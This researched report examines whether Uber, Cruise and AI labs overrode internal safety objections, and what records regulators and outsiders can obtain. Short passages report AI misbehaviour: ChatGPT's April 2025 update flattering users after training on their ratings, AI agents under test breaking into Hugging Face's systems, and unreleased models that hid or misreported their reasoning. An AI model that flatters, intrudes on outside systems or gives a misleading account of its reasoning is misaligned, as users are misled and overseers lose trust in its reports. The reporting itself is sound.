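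Business Insider had described a similar email a month before The Information published Miller's. It said a lead safety driver had written to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash to complain about the drivers' working conditions. This may have been a second warning, or a garbled account of Miller's.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In an emergency, it braked immediately, even if it could only make the crash less severe, and its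 braking could build up four times as fast as before.

Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development team, and gave every ATG employee the right to report a concern and request a halt to testing. An engineer who was worried about the braking change in 2017 would have had no such channel. The NTSB welcomed the reforms but said they only began to address the problems. ATG expected to need four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

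Most of ATG's leaders kept their jobs, and several employees told Business Insider in November 2018 that the culture had not really changed. About five years and $2.5 billion into the project, another manager told Khosrowshahi in a 1,500-word email, which The Information obtained, that the car struggled with "simple routes and simple maneuvers". The manager added that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us".

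## Did the push to expand affect Cruise's safety decisions and its reports to regulators?

By 2023 Cruise was trying to expand quickly. General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of the robotaxi company and by 2024 had put more than $10 billion into it. Cruise had publicly announced a plan to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025. One of the 11 former employees and contract workers interviewed for Mathews (2024), *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*, said the company also had an internal revenue goal of $150 million a year by the end of 2023.

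Cruise began carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for rides in June 2022. By the autumn of 2023 it was offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and preparing for Nashville, Japan and Dubai. One former employee remembered "a constant undertone that GM was watching" and a feeling that Waymo was better. GM had earlier set an ambitious goal of running robotaxis "at scale" in dense cities by 2019, which The Information called into doubt in 2018, citing insiders and internal data.

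GM wrote in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise would deliver its service as soon as possible but that safety would remain "the gating metric". But several former employees told Mathews that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, became focused on scale in 2023, and one claimed that he made deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. Another former employee remembered him talking about drunk-driving deaths at almost every company meeting, so he may have sincerely believed that expanding faster would save lives.

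### Warnings before the crash

One former employee told Mathews, "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much." The employee said the cars froze in the middle of junctions and could not detect objects close to the ground. Staff joked that a Cruise might run over the mayor's cat. But another former employee said Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before their commercial launch in 2022, and that it shrank or stopped the fleet when small problems arose afterwards. Both accounts could be right, because Cruise had only a few cars on the road at first. The first is closer to an engineering objection, but it is unclear who raised the concerns, when, or whether Vogt heard them.

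Better evidence came out in November 2023, when The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes one safety assessment warning that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children". According to the documents, the causes were inadequate software and testing, and the cars had encountered too few children for Cruise to estimate the risk well. In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The cars also struggled to detect large holes in the road, according to a passage from The Intercept that PJ Media (2023) quotes. The Intercept saw video of a car driving right up to a construction pit with workers inside.

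Cruise replied that it was "inaccurate" to say its cars did not detect children or take appropriate care around them. This doesn't quite contradict the assessment, which said the cars might not take *additional* care. Cruise had also partly acted on the warning. According to a safety memo, it ran fewer driverless cars in the daytime, when more children are about, and judged that this reduced the overall risk. Cruise seems to have accepted a risk after reducing it rather than overruled engineering judgement, and no published document shows that anyone asked it to stop the cars and was refused. But Cruise had not fixed the underlying problem, and the public did not know about it.

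### The crash

At 9:29pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The Cruise car braked but ran over her at about 19 mph, less than a second after she landed in its lane. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

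Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, investigated the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. It then misclassified its frontal collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, as the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Carrier Management (2024) also reports that the car had failed to detect the woman's location.

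Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, and San Francisco had repeatedly complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic. Nobody is known to have warned Cruise before the crash that a car might pull over with a person underneath it.

### The decision to keep driving

At 12:40pm the next day, engineers and safety staff showed senior leaders that the car had dragged the woman. They asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix to help its cars detect people under them or outside the area right next to them. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

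This is the closest thing to an override in the Cruise record. People with relevant knowledge raised a specific fault with the decision-makers, who chose to carry on. However, the staff reportedly asked a question, which is weaker than objecting. The recorded reason for refusing was that, according to Cruise, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles.

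That was a weak reason to carry on, because one injury is a poor guide to how often such injuries will happen. The true rate could plausibly have been as high as one every 900,000 miles. More importantly, the leaders now knew that a car could hit somebody and drive on with them underneath. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks, until the California DMV suspended its permit. By early November Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car stationary, so it might have had to ground the fleet for about a month. A month mattered in a race with Waymo, but there is no record of Vogt or West giving that as a reason for keeping the cars on the road.

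### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

After the suspension, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had known and disclosed. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Readers of the report can follow the events of 3 October almost hour by hour.

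| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45am | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car drove on after stopping, apparently with the woman underneath |
| 6:00am and 6:45am | The crisis team and then senior leaders discuss the dragging |
| 10:30am | Cruise briefs NHTSA, but the video cuts out and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30am | Cruise briefs the DMV, again with video problems and without mentioning the dragging |
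| 1:40pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37pm | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, which omits the dragging |
| 3:30pm | San Francisco transit, police and fire officials see the full video and ask about the dragging |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. This worked with the city officials, but in the earlier meetings Wood was playing the video from his home computer over a bad connection. The DMV maintains that it never saw the full version. Quinn Emanuel thinks Wood probably played it in full or tried to, though a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive.

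Cruise staff knew that the dragging mattered. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". Shortly after the DMV meeting, she wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Another employee who attended that meeting reportedly said that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". So by early afternoon, some of the people responsible for briefing the regulators suspected that the agencies had missed the most important fact, but nobody called the agencies back to explain it.

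Cruise treated reporters worse than regulators. It had reason to complain that some of the first news stories blamed its car without mentioning the Nissan. Cruise wrote its first statement before its leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman, but they chose not to correct it once they knew. Well into the afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. Aaron McLear, the head of communications, wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith replies that Cruise had already shared something. He considers misleading the public the most egregious part of the affair.

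Cruise left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA, and a bad connection can't explain that omission. NHTSA's form is meant to collect "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Fenrick, who did know, was one of the two people who had to approve it. The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

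### How far to trust the review

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its main argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that afternoon and showed it to city officials, so hiding it from the DMV would have achieved little. This is a good argument against a plan to conceal the dragging, but a less convincing defence of people who kept quiet after the video had failed.

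Cruise paid for the review, and Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM. Smith points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing from GM's, and almost nothing of what the two companies said to each other. It mentions that GM, to its credit, pressed for a fuller report to NHTSA, but not who did so or in what words. The gap is serious because four of Cruise's seven directors were GM executives, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired the board. The report can't show whether GM's revenue expectations influenced anyone who decided to keep the cars running.

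Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and it could not interview some witnesses because Cruise laid off 24% of its staff in December 2023. According to an employee's notes, one remote operator in Arizona said of the crash that "You could see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after the layoffs. One then declined an interview and the other did not respond. A worker who was in the control room that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked them about the crash.

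Quinn Emanuel's assignment also excluded the safety of the cars, which may be why the report has only a paragraph on the decision not to ground them. Exponent's technical analysis covers the car's behaviour, but Cruise redacted it so heavily that readers can't learn how many exterior camera views the car could record.

Still, the report is harsher than one might expect from a firm the company was paying. It quotes messages that embarrassed senior executives and calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The records it quotes from the time are more useful than its judgement of anyone's intent.

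Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's intent than its own lawyers at Quinn Emanuel did. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a November 2024 agreement in which Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel had not found that intent. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel based its finding mostly on the meetings and the video. A company may also admit to a charge to avoid a trial, and the announcement names no employee who had that intent.

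### The penalties and GM's withdrawal

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement, which let it avoid prosecution if it met the terms for three years. Two months earlier, in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it had agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million. According to the order, Cruise also reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details about the incident and its driving system to four other reports. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the additions suggest that the October reports were not the only incomplete ones. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a separate case over its disclosures, then raised the offer to $112,500. It also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews.

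The fines were tiny for a company that had absorbed $10 billion. Losing the permit did far more damage. Vogt resigned, about 900 people lost their jobs, and GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed and growing competition. It said it would move Cruise's work into its own driver assistance programme.

### Was expansion the reason?

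Cruise's poor disclosure to regulators is well established, partly by its own admission. It has not been established that the company overrode engineering judgement, although its refusal to ground the fleet comes close to an override. There is no evidence in either case that the push to expand was the reason.

Cruise had a commercial reason to keep the DMV happy. The department's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. He offered to reschedule because of the crash, but Cruise kept the appointment and briefed him on the crash then. On 16 October a DMV official hinted that the department wanted to finish dealing with the crash before discussing Cruise's "ramp up plan". A week later, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs asked a political consultant why the DMV had stopped talking about the expansion. The consultant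 learned that the department was about to suspend the permit.

No published message shows anyone keeping quiet about the dragging to protect the expansion. The messages from the night of the crash are mostly about bad press, and one executive wrote that "we are under siege". But bad press also threatened the expansion, so the two motives are hard to separate.

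## Have AI labs released models over the objections of their own testers?

Cruise took about a month to produce the software update that would have kept its car still after the San Francisco crash. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, it restored the old version in about 24 hours. A lab that can undo a release that quickly has less reason than a carmaker to wait for certainty before releasing a model.

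Testing is also quicker, because a lab can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon with no risk to bystanders, and safety testing before a release may take only days or weeks. But the harm is harder to see than a car crash, because a chatbot's bad advice reaches people one at a time and in private. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders began to get emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Those emails could not have shown how many users were in trouble, or whether the chatbot was the cause.

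Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune (2025) that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Labs can partly address her concern by withdrawing a harmful model quickly, but this only helps once someone has noticed the harm.

### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard, a rival to ChatGPT, to some users on 21 March 2023, after asking employees to try it. One employee called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed it. These details come from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report that draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

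In March, members of the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled the evaluation. The New York Times gave a more precise account, which Communications Today reposted. The Times's sources said Gennai took out the evaluation's recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

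Gennai told the Times that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with guardrails and disclaimers.

Gennai's reply seems to concede that she removed the recommendation. Having reviewers describe the risks and leave the decision to someone else is defensible. But the senior leaders may then have read a list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it opposed the launch. If so, the leaders didn't knowingly overrule the reviewers, though it is hard to believe that none of them had heard about the February note. Gennai and her critics disagree about whether she made the risks look smaller, and comparing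 the two versions of the document would show who is right.

The commercial motive is unusually clear. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders declared a "code red". That month Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. She said child safety still needed a score of 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others wanted to release new technology early so that public feedback could improve it.

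### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images, on 13 May 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google's developer conference the next day. One source said the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change.

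The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testers began a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The testers squeezed those tests into a single week, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, defended them. He said a week was enough, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party invitations less damning than they sound, since OpenAI had a tested model to launch either way. It also means that the tests could change which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date.

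OpenAI denied cutting corners and told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's account of preparing for a tight deadline. But the testers' preliminary assessment was that OpenAI could launch the model safely, and they reportedly wanted time to make sure. Such a request can be an engineering objection, because a product nobody has finished testing is arguably not ready. The evidence that Murati refused the request comes from one anonymous source.

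According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people, for example to believe a conspiracy theory. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", and its own rules barred it from releasing a model with a "high" rating. The company blamed the higher score on a flaw in the later tests. OpenAI may have been right, but with more time, it and the researcher could have debated the rating before the launch.

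Kahn and colleagues describe a clearer case four months later, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, but a source said OpenAI overruled them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly wanted to show potential investors that the company was still ahead. If accurate, this is close to a clear example of a company overriding internal objections. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and the reported objection, that o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough, included no specific danger. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations".

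### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", according to 10News. OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded Leike's team and was moving its members into other research groups. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes a joint note in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected the criticism that they were rushing products to market. They also said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model.

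Leike's statement is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about any one launch. He had held a senior position at the company, and he put his name to a complaint that others made only anonymously. But the phrase doesn't mention a product, date or rejected warning, so outsiders can't check it. He is not known to have tested GPT-4o himself, and he soon joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

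### The update that flattered people

OpenAI has itself supplied the best evidence that a lab discounted its testers' doubts. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version the next day.

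OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

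Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and then an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Both sets of results looked good. OpenAI also had experts spend time talking to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. No test before the launch measured sycophancy and, by OpenAI's account, none of the experts explicitly flagged it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

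OpenAI then launched the update despite the experts' misgivings, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

An admission like this is stronger evidence than a leak. OpenAI could check its own records before publishing, and it had no reason to invent a warning it had ignored. A leaker may have seen only part of a decision or may hold a grudge, and readers can't judge either if the leaker is anonymous. But a company also chooses what to admit. OpenAI's account of the testers' doubts and its decision to launch anyway is convincing because it embarrasses the company. Its statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy deserves less trust because it excuses the company.

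The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the new version, known internally as HH, felt off, according to a New York Times investigation that the Khaleej Times also printed.

Commercial pressure probably played some part in the launch, though this is less clear. OpenAI says it launched because of "the positive signals from the users". Four employees told the Times that people were more likely to come back to HH every day, and daily use matters to a company that wants to grow. The company had also hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to a passage quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*.

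A careful engineer with no interest in growth might also have released the model. A few experts had a vague feeling that something was wrong, but the measurements and the user feedback all favoured release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often behave oddly, that it is hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that relying on such impressions "feels risky".

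However, the user data could not settle the testers' doubt, because people often like being flattered and so give a flattering model good ratings. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up ratings and then used them again to judge it in the A/B test, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked.

The episode falls short of an override because the objection was so vague. The testers called the model "slightly off" without saying what might go wrong or for whom. They were still right, and people who have only a few days with a model will often sense a fault before they can name it. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. It promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good.

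### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 produced testimony about two releases. In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports a similar allegation by Musk's lawyer, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely saying that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofits, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this allegation was true. The expert testified that a board of directors should not tolerate such conduct even if the model proved safe.

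Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that this happened in 2022 and that Microsoft at first denied it. Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

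Skipping a review differs from overruling one because testers who haven't examined a model can't have objected to it. Skipping is worse in one way, since the company never learns what they would have objected to.

Witnesses under oath can face prosecution for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them, so their testimony carries more weight than an anonymous interview. Campbell, for example, conceded under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Murati had a strained relationship with Altman, though, and OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The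 lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

### A launch that OpenAI delayed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a major model because of its own test results. AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve its security.

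On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the break-in. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official confirmed that the company planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

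In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI confirmed the critical rating but said its safeguards were now good enough to release the model soon. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI made GPT-4o's tests fit the launch date, but it delayed Astra because of its tests. The delay came at an awkward time, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that they also had to convince governments that their models were safe, so caution had some commercial value. The delay lasted weeks and followed an embarrassing break-in. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, although it had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

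Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed in August that it was using a stronger internal model, "Model 2", and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping Model 2 internal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic cancelled a launch for safety reasons.

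In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The same argument also supports keeping up with competitors, so an outsider can hardly tell whether safety or competition decided the matter.

### Doubts about models not yet released

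*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

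Researchers and employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Marks, a researcher, had said much the same when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that point, because the models involved included one that OpenAI had never released.

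The companies have not released the models in question, so executives have not overruled anyone so far. The employees fear what executives might do. It is unclear how many people "many employees" means, and some of the sources work outside the two companies. But most accounts of overruled engineers appear after a product has failed, and this one came out before any decision to release. If either company does release such a model, the article's date will show that the doubts came first. The employees would still have to show that they had raised a specific objection with the people who made the decision.

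## What records do these disputes leave, and who can obtain them?

An engineer who claims to have objected before a release needs a written record from the time to prove it. Product teams produce plenty of these records, but most stay inside the company. Outsiders usually see them only after a crash, a lawsuit or a leak.

### What a company writes down

Systems engineers and product managers start a project by writing requirement documents, which set out what the product must do, such as how far away a car must detect a pedestrian at night. A team that can't meet a requirement may ask to loosen it, so earlier versions can reveal more than the final one.

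To change something later, an engineer files a change request and reviewers approve or reject it. In software, the request may be only a few lines long, but the tool that stores the code automatically records the author, the reviewers and the time.

Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what the company is doing about it. An entry marked "accepted" should include the name of the person who accepted the risk, so the log can show directly that a decision-maker knew of a danger and went ahead.

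After each round of tests, test engineers report whether the system met its requirements. The results are hard to soften, but they depend on which situations somebody chose to test. Before a release, the safety team may also prepare a safety case, a written argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because a safety case is meant to justify the release, an objection may appear in it only as a problem the team believes it has solved.

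People are franker in emails and chat messages than in formal reports. The Cruise lawyer who wrote that no regulator had "clued in" probably would not have said so in a report. But messages record only part of a discussion, and people exaggerate and joke in them. A resignation letter, such as Evan Nakano's about Autopilot, comes at the end of a dispute and gives the version its writer wants on record.

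### An NTSB investigation

The NTSB investigates only selected highway crashes. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents a year, most of them in aviation, so it relies on help from the companies involved. It makes a manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, and the manufacturer's technical staff help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. Parties may propose findings, but the board's staff do their own analysis.

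Under the board's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), investigators can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the board the findings, even if they contain legally privileged material. The board can also publish confidential business information if necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, after giving the company at least ten days' notice.

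Parties to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation may not release information from it before the board does. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published its own account. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

When an investigation ends, the board puts a public docket on its website, with the investigators' factual reports and the exhibits it considered pertinent. NTSB's *Highway Safety Investigation Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual time for a highway case, and the Tempe investigation took 20 months. A docket is the fullest engineering record that most outsiders ever see. It usually contains less evidence about managers' motives than about the cause of the crash, as in the Tempe case.

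### What a court may use from the NTSB

A federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB report on an accident in civil suits for damages over matters the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* limits this bar to the board's own accident report, which contains its determinations, including the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports are separate documents, and courts may admit them.

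In a suit over the Tempe crash, for example, a jury could not have read the NTSB's conclusion that Uber's self-driving unit had an "inadequate safety culture". It could have seen a factual report on the car's logs, and an expert hired by the plaintiff could have reached the same conclusion independently. But an expert who relies on the NTSB's report risks having that testimony struck out. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

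Calling the investigators as witnesses doesn't avoid the bar. They need approval from the board's general counsel to testify, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of permissible testimony* also prohibits testimony about some of what is in their factual reports.

The bar makes it harder for victims to use the best analysis of a crash. But it also gives a company whose engineers help the board less reason to hold back, because the board's conclusions can't be read out to a jury.

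### A NHTSA information request

NHTSA can demand documents before a crash occurs, and an outsider can sometimes prompt a review. In September 2026 someone petitioned the agency, alleging that Tesla robotaxis had broken the speed limit in active school zones, and included links to three videos. Sixteen days later NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

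In an investigation, NHTSA sends the company a letter of numbered questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about late crash reports, defines "document" broadly. The definition includes drafts, jottings, diaries and appointment books, and treats a copy with a note on it as a separate document. This matters because an engineer's objection may exist only as a comment in the margin of someone else's draft.

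Tesla had six weeks to answer. A company can ask for an extension, but must still send whatever it has by the original date. At the maximum daily fine, a company that ignored one question would pay about $10 million a year and take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. The risk of a court order is probably a stronger reason than the fine for a company of Tesla's size to answer.

The company can withhold privileged documents, but it must list each one with its date, subject, sender, recipients and the reason for withholding it. For confidential business information it submits two copies, a complete one for the agency and a redacted one for the public. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) that one set of answers would reveal its software's capabilities, the data its cars record and its "internal investigative processes". An outsider would need to see those processes to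 learn how Tesla handles a warning. In another case Tesla asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity".

NHTSA still publicly describes some of what it learns. The public learned from a summary by NHTSA (2026) when Tesla began its update for detecting poor visibility, and from one of the agency's letters about "Radar Saves Us."

Anyone can ask for the rest under the Freedom of Information Act, which has an exemption for business secrets. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) points out that agencies hold much company information that could educate the public about safety risks, such as Boeing's submissions to get the 737 MAX recertified. A request can take years if the agency resists. *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe) describes a researcher who had to sue NHTSA for the data behind its claim that Tesla's crash rate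 had dropped after the company added Autosteer. A film company asked the SEC for records in February 2024, and the SEC fought it over a recording of the agency's 2018 interview with Musk. A judge ordered the recording's release in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Must Release Recording of Musk Interview With Investigators* (2026).

### What a redacted crash report can still show

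Companies must also file a report after certain crashes, whether or not NHTSA is investigating them. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report after it first hears of such a crash. This deadline applies if the automation was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as hearing of the crash, even if the company hasn't verified the facts.

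A company can claim confidentiality for only three parts of the form: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. These are also the parts that would best show whether a known weakness played a role.

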